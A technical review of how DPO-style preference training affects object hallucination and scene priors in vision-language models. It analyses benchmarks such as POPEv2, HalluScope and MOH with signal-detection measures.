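Researchers trained Qwen2-VL-2B with DPO and two of its variants and computed the gain for 2,000 of the training examples. The values clustered near zero for all three methods. They conclude that preference training leaves models blind to context.

The model had the picture both with and without the caption. If the picture already shows everything in the caption, a model that uses the picture well gains little from the caption. Near-zero values are therefore not evidence that the model ignores the image.

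The definition also compares the trained model with the reference model. Let G be the amount by which the caption raises the log odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one. As Ko and colleagues derive in an appendix,

CPG = β · (G after training − G before training)

If the caption raises the log odds by 3 both before and after training, the gain is zero, even though the model relies heavily on the caption. If the effect grows from 3 to 5, the gain with β = 0.1 is only 0.2. So values near zero mean that training hardly changed how much the caption matters.

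Their remedy, C²-DPO, adds two terms to the DPO loss. One is −log σ(CPG), which rewards a larger gain. The other is the DPO loss computed without the caption, which keeps the model from enlarging the gain by doing worse when the caption is missing. The table shows results for Qwen2-VL-2B, in percent.

| Training | Descriptions with an absent object (Object HalBench) | Descriptions with a hallucination (AMBER) |
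|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1 | 35.5 |
| DPO, no captions | 6.0 | 39.9 |
| DPO with captions | 2.5 | 17.5 |
| C²-DPO, caption removed | 1.6 | 16.1 |
| C²-DPO, picture removed | 1.6 | 18.2 |

DPO with captions lowered the first score from 16.1% to 2.5% while its contextual preference gain stayed near or below zero, so most of the improvement did not require a larger gain. If the first test had the usual 300 requests, the further drop to 1.6% is about three descriptions. The last row bears most directly on whether the image is underused. There, Ko and colleagues removed the picture and kept the caption, which rewards the model for a preference that depends on the picture. This improved the first score over DPO with captions, but not the second. They suggest that removing the picture makes a poorer contrast because it takes away the main evidence.

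### When the preferred answer becomes less likely too

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards, so it can fall while both answers become less likely. Suppose training lowers the probability of "window" from 24% to 10% and of "sink" from 67% to 2%, and raises that of "clock" from 9% to 88%. The loss is then 0.57, lower than the 0.60 in the first example, even though the model now usually reports a clock that neither caption mentions.

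Preference training can lower the loss while also lowering the average log probability of the preferred answers. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports it on test data as well as training data. Razin and colleagues produced it in text-only models with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

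Razin and colleagues explain displacement by the geometry of the model's word vectors. Each word has an output vector, and its logit is high when the hidden state points in a similar direction. A training step moves the hidden state along the difference between the vectors of the preferred and the rejected word. When the two words are similar, their vectors mostly cancel, and the remaining difference may point towards an unrelated or opposite word. For longer answers, they found that pairs with similar hidden states cause the most displacement. Caption pairs that differ in one object may be especially prone to it.

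Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ACPO*, argue that in vision-language models the lost probability goes to words favoured by language priors, and displacement therefore causes hallucinations. They attribute the displacement to words that both answers share, such as the names of objects actually in the picture. They say that penalising the rejected answer also penalises these words in the preferred one. This can't happen to shared words that come before the answers first differ, because their contributions cancel exactly, but it could happen to later ones.

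Their remedy weakens the penalty on the rejected answer once the two answers are far enough apart:

loss = −log σ(r(y⁺) − α · r(y⁻)), with α = [r(y⁺) − 0.1 · (number of tokens in both answers)] / r(y⁻)

The method limits α to values between 0 and 1, and the training step treats it as a constant. For two answers of 50 tokens each, the target is 10. If the rewards are +2 and −5, α is 1.6, the limit reduces it to 1, and the loss equals the DPO loss. If the rewards are +5 and −10, α is 0.5 and the push against the rejected answer is half as strong. In practice, Huang and colleagues kept α between 0.3 and 0.95.

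When InternVL3-14B was trained with DPO, the reward of the preferred answers rose at first, then fell to about +2, while that of the rejected answers fell to −25. With ACPO, the two rewards settled near +10 and −20. Because +2 is still positive, the preferred answers remained more likely than before DPO training, so on average no displacement had occurred by Razin and colleagues' definition. DPO had lost part of an earlier gain, which is a milder problem than displacement.

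On POPE's yes/no questions about objects, the same model scored 88.5 before training, 86.9 after DPO and 89.2 after ACPO, and an 8-billion-parameter version showed the same pattern. DPO can therefore make these answers worse, but the single score doesn't show whether the model reported more absent objects or missed more present ones, so it doesn't establish that priors had overridden the image. The 320,000 training pairs are private. For descriptions, GPT-4o wrote the preferred answers and a different model wrote the rejected ones, sometimes without the picture or by continuing a fragment of the preferred answer, so style alone may have distinguished many of these pairs.

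mDPO contains a simpler remedy, an added term −log σ(r(y⁺)) that rewards a positive reward for the preferred answer. Removing it from Bunny's training raised the share of descriptions with an absent object from 27.0% to 34.3%.

### Pairs built from a co-occurrence graph

A researcher who wants to weaken a co-occurrence prior can choose rejected answers that contain the mistakes it produces. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations*, do this with a method called APASI, which needs no human labels and no second model:

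1. The model describes about 23,000 pictures. These descriptions become the preferred answers, including any mistakes they contain.
2. A program extracts the objects from each description and builds a graph. Each object is a node, and the weight of the line between two objects reflects how often the descriptions mention both.
3. For each description, the program picks about a fifth of the sentences for replacement. Later sentences are up to twice as likely to be picked, because hallucinations are more common there.
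4. It looks up an object that often accompanies those in the remaining sentences but is missing from the description.
5. The model receives the preceding text and an opening such as "There is a table", but no picture, and completes the sentence. The description with this new sentence is the rejected answer.

In one example, a man stands in a courtyard with a kite. The rejected description adds a table nearby, "possibly for holding the kite or other items".

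The graph records which objects the model mentions together, so it reflects the model's own associations more closely than counts from labelled photographs do. However, it uses plain frequency, so common objects such as tables and people rank high for many scenes, as they do in POPE's adversarial list. Lu and colleagues report that 98% of LLaVA-1.5's hallucinated objects co-occur with correct ones, but this figure is not very informative if nearly any two objects appear together somewhere. They also report that 68% were among the five most frequent companions, which is more informative, although common objects inflate this figure too.

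They also varied how they made the rejected answers. The table shows the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions that mention an absent object.

| Rejected answers | Descriptions with an absent object |
|---|---|
| No preference training | 51.0% |
| Sentence about a frequent companion | 38.1% |
| Sentence about a random absent object | 44.4% |
| Sentence written without a suggested object | 66.7% |
| Only the object's name replaced | 49.6% |

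Training with frequently co-occurring objects lowered the rate by 12.9 points and training with random objects lowered it by 6.6, so about half of the effect doesn't depend on the choice of object. That half could come from a general reluctance to add objects, which would correspond to lower constants for many words. Recall or coverage figures would help to check this, but Lu and colleagues do not report them. When they suggested no object, the model sometimes wrote a true sentence, which training then taught it to avoid.

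The rejected sentences also begin with one of 21 fixed openings, and the model writes them without the picture, so they may be as easy to recognise from the text as POVID's insertions. Not every pair with an absent table has a counterpart in which a real table makes the difference, because that requires the replaced sentence to have happened to mention a table that was there.

After training, removing the picture changed the model's next-word probabilities in descriptions more than it had before. Lu and colleagues take this to mean that the model relies less on language priors. But the picture supplies the scene as well as evidence about each object, so this difference could grow even if the co-occurrence prior stayed the same.

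Training made the model much less likely to mention absent objects in its descriptions, but hardly better at answering whether an object was present. With 130,000 pairs instead of 23,000, the share of descriptions with an absent object fell from 51.0% to 23.2%, while the F1 score on POPE's yes/no questions fell from 85.9 to 85.0. Lu and colleagues point out that the training targets descriptions, not yes/no questions. When they asked the model to describe the picture before answering, the trained version scored 87.4 and the original 86.9.

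## Removing a prior and suppressing it: definitions and predictions

Preference training can make a model report fewer sinks in kitchens without one in three ways:

- *Removal*: the kitchen no longer raises the odds of a sink more than the evidence warrants.
- *Suppression*: the kitchen raises the odds as much as before, but the model needs more evidence before it says "yes", or avoids the word "sink".
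- *Better use of the image*: the model gets more evidence from the worktop, while the scene keeps its weight.

One training run can do some of each. In the expression a · (image evidence) + b · (scene prior) + k, removal lowers b relative to a, and suppression lowers k. Raising a has almost the same effect on yes/no answers as lowering b, because an answer depends only on the terms' relative sizes. The third case therefore covers only training that improves the evidence itself, for instance by letting finer details of the image affect the answer.

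### The gap between expected and unrelated objects

All three changes lower the false-alarm rate for sinks, so a test also needs absent objects that don't fit the scene. The strength of a prior can then be defined as

G = z(F for absent objects that fit) − z(F for absent objects that don't)

where F is the false-alarm rate and z is the conversion to standard deviations used earlier for d', so that 40% becomes −0.25 and 3% becomes −1.88. The log odds of the two rates would serve about as well. A uniform shift towards "no" takes the same amount off both terms and leaves G unchanged, while removal shrinks it.

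In the invented kitchen test, the model wrongly reported a sink in 40% of the pictures and a suitcase in 3%. Suppose it recognises 90% of real sinks. The table shows three ways of halving the false sink reports, assuming normally distributed evidence with equal spread. The last column gives sensitivity (d') for sinks.

| Change | False sinks | False suitcases | Real sinks found | G | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
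| None | 40% | 3% | 90% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Suppression | 20% | 0.7% | 76% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Partial removal | 20% | 3% | 76% | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Better evidence | 20% | 3% | 93% | 1.1 | 2.4 |

The difference in percentage points doesn't distinguish the three cases, because it falls from 37 to between 17 and 19 in all of them. G separates suppression from the other two. G shrinks both when the prior is removed and when the evidence improves, since any prior matters less when the evidence is strong, so a smaller G points to removal only if d' has not risen.

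The degree of removal is the share of G that disappears, here 36%. Kitchens do contain more sinks than suitcases, so part of the original gap was justified and 36% is a minimum. G is therefore more useful for comparing one model before and after training than for judging a single model. Asking about sinks in both kitchens and garages would also avoid comparing objects that differ in size or appearance.

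### What d' and c show on POPEv2

Sensitivity and criterion come from the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

A negative c means the model leans towards "yes". *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) applies both measures to vision-language models' answers about whether two pictures show the same animal. For x "yes" answers out of n, it uses a rate of (x + 0.5)/(n + 1) instead of x/n, because z is infinite at rates of 0% and 100%.

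POPEv2, a test Li and colleagues built for their work on training bias, allows the same calculation for models with preference training. It consists of 500 MSCOCO photographs and a copy of each in which a black rectangle covers one object. The question is always whether that object is in the image. The object takes up 5 to 25% of the photograph, and annotators checked that the rectangle hid it completely.

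Li and colleagues also propose Obliviate, an unlearning method, which trains a model to stop producing something it has learned. LLaVA-1.5 first describes pictures from its own training data. A program picks out the phrases that mention an object absent from the picture, and further training makes those phrases less likely. The model also continues ordinary training on correct answers so that it keeps its other abilities. The training changes only the language-modelling head, which has about 2% of the parameters.

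The published comparison of methods gives F1 scores and false-alarm rates but not hit rates. With equal numbers of present and hidden objects, F1 = 2H/(1 + H + F), so

H = F1 · (1 + F) / (2 − F1)

The values of H, d' and c below are calculated in this way from the published tables.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 95.4% | 51.0% | 1.66 | −0.86 |
| with HA-DPO | 94.4% | 46.4% | 1.68 | −0.75 |
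| with POVID, using F1 | 92.5% | 37.2% | 1.77 | −0.56 |
| with POVID, using the share of "yes" | 96.4% | 37.2% | 2.13 | −0.74 |
| with VCD | 97.4% | 50.8% | 1.92 | −0.98 |
| with Obliviate | 82.0% | 15.8% | 1.92 | +0.04 |

HA-DPO and POVID both use preference training. HA-DPO trains the model to prefer corrected versions of its own answers. POVID has two rows because its published figures contradict each other. Its F1 score implies a hit rate of 92.5%, but its share of "yes" answers implies 96.4%, and the tables don't show which is right. VCD involves no training and instead contrasts the model's predictions for the picture with its predictions for a distorted copy.

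HA-DPO changed very little. Obliviate raised the share of correct "no" answers about hidden objects from 49% to 84%, which Li and colleagues interpret as better perception and less training bias. But if the original model had kept its d' of 1.66 and only its criterion had moved to +0.04, that share would already have reached 81%. About 32 of the 35 points could come from the criterion alone. With 500 pictures of each kind, each d' in the table is uncertain by about ±0.2, so the rise from 1.66 to 1.92 may be partly chance, while the change in the criterion is far too large to be explained that way.

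The same calculation for the other six models that Li and colleagues trained with Obliviate supports this reading. The criterion moved closer to zero in all six, while d' changed by between −0.08 and +0.37. Qwen2-VL-2B was initially slightly biased toward answering "no", and Obliviate raised its false-alarm rate from 5.8% to 8.4%. Rebalancing "yes" and "no" answers would cause that increase, but unlearning an expectation about scenes should not.

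A higher d' also would not show that the prior had become weaker. The two pictures in each POPEv2 pair show the same scene, so the scene's effect on the answers largely cancels out of d' and appears in c, together with any general readiness to say "yes". VCD and Obliviate have the same d' and very different criteria. A weaker prior and a stricter criterion would both raise c, so a higher c would not show which had occurred. Distinguishing them would require questions about absent objects that don't fit the scene, which POPEv2 doesn't include.

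Two features of the test also make a "yes" harder to interpret. The black rectangle only hides the object, like the grey box over the sink. The photographs come from MSCOCO's training set, which LLaVA-1.5 was trained on. The model scored higher on a version made from unfamiliar photographs, so its answers may partly reflect memorized pictures.

### Companions and random objects after preference training

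HalluScope has the questions that POPEv2 lacks. Khayatan and colleagues used it to test LLaVA-1.5-7B before and after several kinds of preference training, so G can be calculated from their results. The rates are percentages, and the companions are objects absent from the image.

| Training | Present objects found | Random objects reported | Companions reported | G | Captions with an absent object |
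|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9 | 10.8 | 41.5 | 1.02 | 53.0 |
| SENTINEL | 92.1 | 8.6 | 34.6 | 0.97 | 9.0 |
| OPA-DPO | 85.6 | 4.7 | 22.8 | 0.93 | 10.2 |
| Antidote | 94.9 | 11.7 | 46.1 | 1.09 | 22.2 |
| HalluVL-DPO | 84.3 | 4.8 | 18.7 | 0.77 | 14.8 |

SENTINEL trains on corrections to early sentences of a description. OPA-DPO comes from Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*. They argue that DPO can hardly teach a model answers it would almost never give on its own, so they fine-tune the model on answers corrected by GPT-4V before applying DPO. HalluVL-DPO is Khayatan and colleagues' own method, and the version used here gives more weight to pairs with a clear contrast. The Antidote row shows their reimplementation of an earlier method, with settings they tuned themselves.

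OPA-DPO almost halved the false reports of companions but lowered G by only 9%. It also made the model miss nearly three times as many objects that were present. Most of its effect on these questions is therefore suppression. HalluVL-DPO lowered G by 24%, which is the best sign of removal in the table. Khayatan and colleagues describe a shift towards caution, and consider it worthwhile where false reports do more harm than omissions.

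The same version of HalluVL-DPO barely changed G in the two Qwen models tested. G stayed at 0.77 in Qwen2-VL-7B and rose from 0.80 to 0.82 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

Even the 24% could come from a criterion shift if the evidence about random objects varies more than the evidence about companions. The same shift then moves z less for random objects, and G shrinks although the prior is unchanged. The spread for random objects would have to be about 1.6 times the spread for companions. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) found differences of this size in text models, though between correct and incorrect answers. With access to the logits, one could check this by lowering the untrained model's "yes" logit by a constant until its "yes" rate for random objects matches the trained model's. If its "yes" rate for companions is still higher than the trained model's, a uniform shift can't explain the whole change.

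### Predictions for other tests

| Test | If training suppressed the prior | If training removed it | If the evidence improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| New scenes and objects | Objects outside the training pairs still follow the scene | G is smaller for these objects too | d' is higher for these objects too |
| Another question format | The error persists where training did not reach | The error becomes rarer in every format | The error becomes rarer in every format |
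| Repeated sampling | The expected object turns up in some answers, far more often than unrelated ones | It turns up about as often as the evidence warrants | All absent objects turn up less often |
| Question that presupposes the object | The model accepts expected objects more readily than unrelated ones | This difference shrinks | The model rejects false assumptions and still accepts true ones |
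| Brief retraining | The error returns quickly, even for objects not in the new data | It returns no faster than a model learns a new association | Little returns |
| Internal activations | Erasing the stove still lowers the odds of a sink as much as before | Erasing it matters less | A probe separates kitchens with and without sinks better |

No single row is decisive, because training can weaken a prior for only some objects or formats. Researchers have compared preference-trained models with versions that lack this training on the first, second and fourth tests.

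Results on HalluScope partly answer the question for new scenes. HalluVL-DPO was trained on generated images, while HalluScope uses photographs, so HalluVL-DPO's lower G in LLaVA-1.5 carried over to a new kind of picture, though not necessarily to objects that the training pairs never mentioned.

### Changing the question

SENTINEL is the clearest case of an effect that depends on the format. It cut the share of captions that mention an absent object from 53% to 9%, yet the model still reported more than a third of companions when asked about them directly, and G barely changed. Lu and colleagues' APASI had a similar effect, with far fewer errors in descriptions but no gain on yes/no questions. In both cases, the scene evidently still biased the model towards these objects, but the bias had much less effect on its captions.

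Antidote's results differ just as much between question formats. When a HalluScope question assumed that a companion object was present, the retrained model rejected the assumption 82% of the time, up from 6%. Asked directly whether the same objects were there, it said "yes" slightly more often than before training, so it had learned to object to one kind of question. HalluVL-DPO rejected the assumption 85% of the time, but its training data included such questions. When Khayatan and colleagues left one type of question out of the training data, performance fell mainly on tests with similar questions.

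A model can also reach a high rejection rate by rejecting more presuppositions whether or not they are true. On CP-Bench, which has equal numbers of true and false presuppositions, HalluVL-DPO raised LLaVA-1.5's rejection rate from 0.5% to 74% for false presuppositions and from 0% to 28% for true ones. These rates correspond to a d' of about 1.2, so the model does distinguish false presuppositions from true ones, but not nearly as well as one would infer from the 74% alone.

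Presupposing questions are harder than direct ones because the model has to detect, unprompted, that the object is missing (*From Routing Signals to Selective Review*, 2026). The templates in *PVFH-Bench* (2026) could supply the presupposing questions about unrelated objects that HalluScope lacks. In one template, the question is whether an absent object is to the left or the right of a present one, which works equally well for a baseball cap and a statue.

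Rewording the question can also show whether a model has become more cautious about reporting objects or just more likely to answer "no" however the question is worded. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) separated the two in text models by asking both whether using a tool was wise and whether it would be a mistake, so that "no" to the second question meant going ahead. Reluctance to act shifts the model's criterion in the same direction under both wordings, while a preference for "no" shifts it in opposite directions. The average of the criteria from the two wordings therefore measures the reluctance, and half their difference measures the preference for "no". In four of the 16 models tested, the apparent caution was mostly a preference for "no". For the kitchen example, the reversed question could be "Is the image free of sinks?"

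Dong and colleagues also moved the criterion directly by steering a model's activations and then training the model to imitate its own steered answers. Sensitivity did not change significantly, and the criterion shift carried over to six other tests. A lasting change in a model's weights can therefore generalise to new tasks and still be pure suppression. Training on correct answers, by contrast, raised sensitivity and also moved the criterion.

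### Sampling again and training again

If training lowers the probability of "yes" from 60% to 40%, a model that always picks the most likely answer stops reporting the sink. If its answers are sampled instead, about four in ten will still report one. Repeated sampling can therefore reveal a push that a single answer can miss. But it also picks up rare errors. An object with a 5% chance of appearing in each description will appear in at least one of ten descriptions about 40% of the time, so the comparison with unrelated objects matters here too.

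The temperature, which sets how random the samples are, should stay the same before and after training, because raising it changed both sensitivity and criterion in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*. Ling and colleagues' repeated-sampling experiment did not compare models before and after preference training, so it can't show what such training does to a prior.

The evidence on brief retraining comes from unlearning. In *Beyond Superficial Unlearning*, Fang, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested EFUF, which trains a model to avoid phrases about objects that CLIP scores as a poor match for the picture. They then retrained the model on a few of the original examples with hallucinations. Their own method, SARE, reduces hallucinations while simulating the weight change most likely to bring them back. The table shows the percentage of captions that mention an object absent from the picture.

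| Model and method | Before unlearning | After unlearning | After 140 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, EFUF | 49.4 | 41.8 | 48.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, SARE | 49.4 | 34.4 | 34.6 |
| mPLUG-Owl-7B, EFUF | 69.6 | 43.6 | 59.1 |
| mPLUG-Owl-7B, SARE | 69.6 | 37.3 | 45.8 |

Fang and colleagues conclude that EFUF only suppresses hallucinations. The automatic scores are consistent with this, at least for LLaVA-1.5, where almost the whole gain disappeared after retraining. But in human ratings of the same model, the error rate was 42% before unlearning, 24% after it and 29% after retraining, so more than two thirds of the gain remained.

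The retraining examples contain hallucinations, so they may also teach the error again. A stricter test would retrain the model on false reports of other objects and check whether it again reports sinks that aren't there. Training on about 10,000 ordinary examples from the original data, which is closer to what a developer might do, returned the EFUF version of LLaVA-1.5 to 48.2%. The SARE version rose only to 37.9%.

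Fang and colleagues also trained a model with DPO, but they compared only its general abilities and training cost, not whether its hallucinations came back. Their result therefore shows that a drop in hallucinations can be fragile, but not whether a drop produced by preference training such as DPO is fragile.

### Whether mitigation is only caution

Mentioning fewer objects is also a form of suppression. In *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (September 2026) examined how much this explains the success of six methods for reducing hallucination. All six change how a trained model generates answers, and none involves preference training. The study used LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and InstructBLIP, each with about 7 billion parameters.

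Fazli and colleagues paired each hallucination score with recall or coverage. For LLaVA-NeXT, versions with fewer hallucinations also tended to mention fewer real objects, with correlations of 0.73 on CHAIR and 0.70 on AMBER. They call this risk suppression. VCD and a related method increased mentions of both real and false objects. Fine-grained perception on a separate test improved by more than one point in only two of 18 combinations of model and method.

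Six methods per model is a small sample for a correlation, and a correlation across methods is weak evidence about any one of them. Two of the six, CAAC and CEI, reduced hallucinations on CHAIR without lowering recall, so caution is a poor explanation for their results. Differences in length alone could also explain why the two scores are correlated. The study gives good reason to always report recall, but it does not measure priors, because it never compares expected objects with unrelated ones.

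### What post-training changes inside text models

In *Represented but misread* (November 2026), Laubrock compared probes with answers in six open text models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. The comparison covered the models before and after post-training, the stages that turn a pretrained language model into an assistant. In the main task, the models judged whether a German text came from a person or an AI. Probes separated the two kinds well, with a median d' between 1.35 and 3.70 depending on the type of text. The models' own answers were often close to chance, and some models ranked human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. Post-training lowered the d' of the answers by a further 0.34 on average.

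Probes trained on a model before post-training lost almost no performance afterwards at the positions of the text itself, but much more at the last position, where the answer forms. Post-training had mainly changed the readout. This change sometimes helped, making poor answers much better on negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". In most of the models with intermediate checkpoints, the change came with supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and the later preference stages added little. A vision study that compares only the original and final versions of a model could therefore mistake the effect of supervised fine-tuning for that of preference training.

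Another experiment tested priors directly by stating in the prompt that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. This difference should shift the log odds of every answer by log 16, or 2.77. Before post-training, the models shifted by only 0.18 to 1.40. Afterwards, five of the six shifted by 3.67 to 10.93, but their log odds had also become more extreme in general, so the larger shifts may not mean that they gave the prior far too much weight. Relative to how much the log odds varied between texts of the same kind, the shift increased much less, from 0.9 to 3.3 standard deviations before post-training to 2.0 to 5.3 after.

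The same complication would arise if a researcher erased the stove from kitchen pictures and measured how far the log odds of a sink fell. A larger fall after preference training could mean a stronger prior or just more extreme log odds, so the researcher would have to divide the fall by the spread in log odds among similar pictures. Laubrock's models received their prior in words and saw no images, so we still need to measure how preference training changes a prior learned from pictures.

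## What preference-trained models report when the expected object is gone

Yang and colleagues hid objects that the scene makes likely and checked whether preference-trained models still reported them. They used the Masked-Object-Hallucination benchmark (MOH), which they released in February 2026. In a typical picture, a mask covers the train on a railway line, so the tracks still suggest a train but none is visible.

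### How the benchmark hides objects and selects pictures

The team made the pictures from MSCOCO photographs in four steps:

1. The detector Grounding DINO searches a photograph for objects of MSCOCO's 80 kinds, with the help of a list of synonyms.
2. A program masks the objects of one kind and runs the detector again, repeating this until the detector finds no more of them. One photograph can yield several pictures, each with a different kind of object hidden.
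3. A vision-language model describes each masked picture ten times, with some randomness. The picture passes if at least five of the ten descriptions mention the hidden object.
4. The team repeats the third step with LLaVA-1.5 and several Qwen models, and keeps only the pictures that pass for all of them.

The team sorted the roughly 800 remaining pictures by hand into ten settings. The objects models reported most often included sinks in bathrooms, boats on waterfronts and trains on railways.

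MOH has two scores. The description rate is the share of detailed descriptions that mention the hidden object. A model can lower this rate by writing less, but not by naming more real objects, which would lower CHAIRi. The yes/no rate is the share of "yes" answers to questions such as "Is there any visible train in the image?", for which the right answer is always "no".

### SENTINEL and other methods on masked pictures

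The first table covers LLaVA-1.5-7B. Its first column of figures comes from Object HalBench, which uses ordinary photographs. All figures are percentages, and lower is better.

| Preference training | Ordinary pictures: descriptions with an absent object | Masked pictures: descriptions with the hidden object | Masked pictures: "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 68.6 | 52.2 |
| HA-DPO | 37.0 | 63.4 | 45.2 |
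| Re-Align | 36.2 | 49.0 | 49.9 |
| mDPO | 30.7 | 53.2 | 50.7 |
| SENTINEL | 5.5 | 38.8 | 38.3 |
| HII-DPO | 4.0 | 18.8 | 28.1 |

SENTINEL removed about 90% of the faulty descriptions of ordinary pictures. On masked pictures, it reduced reports of the hidden object by 43% in descriptions and by 27% in yes/no answers. The model still reported the hidden object almost 40% of the time in both cases.

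SENTINEL's training data may explain part of this difference. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* describes how the model writes several candidates for the next sentence of a description and two detectors check the objects in each. A candidate becomes the preferred answer if both detectors find its objects, and the rejected answer if both fail to find one of them. SENTINEL ignores objects on which the detectors disagree. It then adds a correct sentence to the description and repeats the process, which produced 8,600 pairs for the 7B model.

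These pairs teach the model to avoid the first false object in a description. Correcting an early sentence also made false objects rarer in later sentences. Descriptions can therefore improve greatly even if the model associates each object with the scene as strongly as before. A yes/no answer has no earlier sentences, so it can't benefit from their correction.

The next table gives the results for LLaVA-1.5-13B. HSA-DPO gives more weight to pairs with severe hallucinations, and DPO uses the same pairs with the ordinary loss.

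| Preference training | Ordinary pictures: descriptions with an absent object | Masked pictures: descriptions with the hidden object | Masked pictures: "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0 | 67.9 | 69.5 |
| Re-Align | 38.4 | 51.1 | 39.4 |
| mDPO | 33.3 | 48.3 | 45.6 |
| DPO | 6.7 | 35.0 | 46.2 |
| HSA-DPO | 5.0 | 28.2 | 45.3 |
| SENTINEL | 4.5 | 36.5 | 56.8 |
| HII-DPO | 2.9 | 17.5 | 43.8 |

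The methods rank differently depending on the test. Among the trained 13B models, Re-Align, which trains on comparisons with similar pictures, has the worst description rate but the best yes/no rate. SENTINEL is among the best on ordinary pictures but has the worst yes/no rate. Yang and colleagues write that methods that compare pictures, such as Re-Align and mDPO, work especially well on yes/no questions. That holds only for the larger model, since both methods lowered the 7B model's yes/no rate by less than three points.

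Each rate is based on one answer for each of 800 pictures, so a rate near 50% is uncertain by about 3.5 points either way. HII-DPO's 43.8% is therefore hard to distinguish from the 45 to 46% of HSA-DPO, mDPO and DPO.

Yang and colleagues measured the SENTINEL figures for ordinary pictures themselves. SENTINEL's developers report slightly lower rates, 4.3% for the 7B model and 3.3% for the 13B model.

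### Training on masked pictures

HII-DPO, Yang and colleagues' own method, trains a model on masked pictures in which that model has reported the hidden object. The team made these pictures from 8,000 photographs in Visual Genome, another collection, and used different photographs for the benchmark. As in SENTINEL, the two answers in a pair share a beginning and differ in one sentence. For a kitchen with the sink masked, the preferred sentence might be "Several jars stand on the counter" and the rejected one "The counter has a sink". The team used Grounding DINO to determine which objects are absent and trained with the ordinary DPO loss.

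Yang and colleagues explain in an appendix why this should work, using the same log-odds identity as in the kitchen examples. They argue that training can either strengthen the visual evidence or weaken the prior. Training could also satisfy these pairs by lowering the constant for the word "sink", a possibility they leave out. Little in the data penalises that solution, because the recipe adds no matching pairs in which the sink is visible and the better sentence mentions it.

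Their prior also depends only on the text, so the evidence term includes the effect of the whole image. If a visible stove makes the model more likely to report a sink, that increase counts as visual evidence in their formula. Strengthening this term could therefore strengthen a co-occurrence prior.

To help separate the effect of selecting pictures from the effect of masking, the team trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on pictures with randomly chosen objects masked, keeping the detector, masking and pair construction the same. The description rate fell from 68.6% to 37.2%, compared with 18.8% for HII-DPO. The yes/no rate fell from 52.2% to 40.3%, compared with 28.1% for HII-DPO. So about 63% of HII-DPO's gain in descriptions and half of its gain in yes/no answers did not require pictures that had already misled the model.

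The rest of the gain depends on selecting such pictures, perhaps because they weaken the prior more effectively. But the selected pictures probably contain more of the objects that MOH hides, such as sinks, boats and trains, and lower constants for those words would also produce an extra gain.

Yang and colleagues also used masked pictures as contrasts in SENTINEL. As in mDPO, the preferred description has to become more likely with the original picture than with an altered one, in this case the masked picture. Random crops can remove the setting as well as the object, but the original and masked pictures show the same kitchen, so most of the scene's contribution cancels, along with the constant for "sink". This objective therefore comes closer than HII-DPO's pairs to rewarding evidence about the object itself.

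The resulting 7B model has the lowest rates of all the LLaVA-1.5 versions in the paper, at 1.5% on ordinary pictures and, on masked ones, 8.6% for descriptions and 13.5% for yes/no answers. It is less accurate than SENTINEL alone on general tests, scoring 77.0% versus 78.4% on VQAv2 (questions about photographs) and 67.9% versus 69.2% on ScienceQA.

Yang and colleagues say the model becomes more cautious and its descriptions shorter because the comparison penalises the whole description when a mask hides one object, even though most of the description is still true. They give no recall or coverage figures to show how large the effect is. The model could also lower the loss by making any detailed description less likely whenever it detects a mask, and every picture in MOH contains a mask.

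### Results for three Qwen models

The team also applied HII-DPO to three Qwen models that are newer than LLaVA-1.5. The table shows percentages before and after this training.

| Model | Ordinary pictures: descriptions with an absent object | Masked pictures: descriptions with the hidden object | Masked pictures: "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 15.3 → 2.9 | 59.0 → 15.5 | 4.1 → 4.7 |
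| Qwen2-VL-7B | 14.3 → 4.2 | 58.0 → 20.0 | 11.5 → 9.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 15.0 → 2.8 | 47.0 → 17.4 | 3.6 → 2.2 |

Before HII-DPO, these models mentioned the hidden object in about half of their descriptions but answered "yes" to questions about it at most 11.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues suggest that errors accumulate in long answers. But they also selected the pictures by their effect on descriptions, which raises the rate of mentions more than the rate of "yes" answers.

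The low yes/no rates could mean that the Qwen models detect that the object isn't visible but mention it anyway when they write freely. They could also reflect a general tendency to answer "no". Qwen2.5-VL-7B missed 30% of the ordinary companions in Xu and colleagues' unedited pictures, so this tendency probably explains part of the result. MOH can't show how much, because it has no questions about objects that are present.

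### The argument for suppression

The MOH results support an argument that preference training mostly suppresses the prior. Applied to SENTINEL and LLaVA-1.5-7B, it has four premises:

1. On ordinary photographs, training removed about 90% of the descriptions with an absent object.
2. When a mask hides an expected object, the trained model still reports it almost two times in five.
3. The scene causes these reports, because the object itself isn't visible.
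4. If training had removed the prior, the model would have stopped reporting hidden objects too.

If all four hold, the prior survived training and mostly stopped affecting descriptions of ordinary pictures.

The 90% fall and the smaller falls on masked pictures are not directly comparable. The 90% figure covers any absent object in a description, whereas the masked-picture figures cover one particular object, and the masked pictures are also harder. In log odds, SENTINEL's effect was about 3.0 on ordinary descriptions, 1.2 on masked descriptions and 0.6 on masked yes/no answers.

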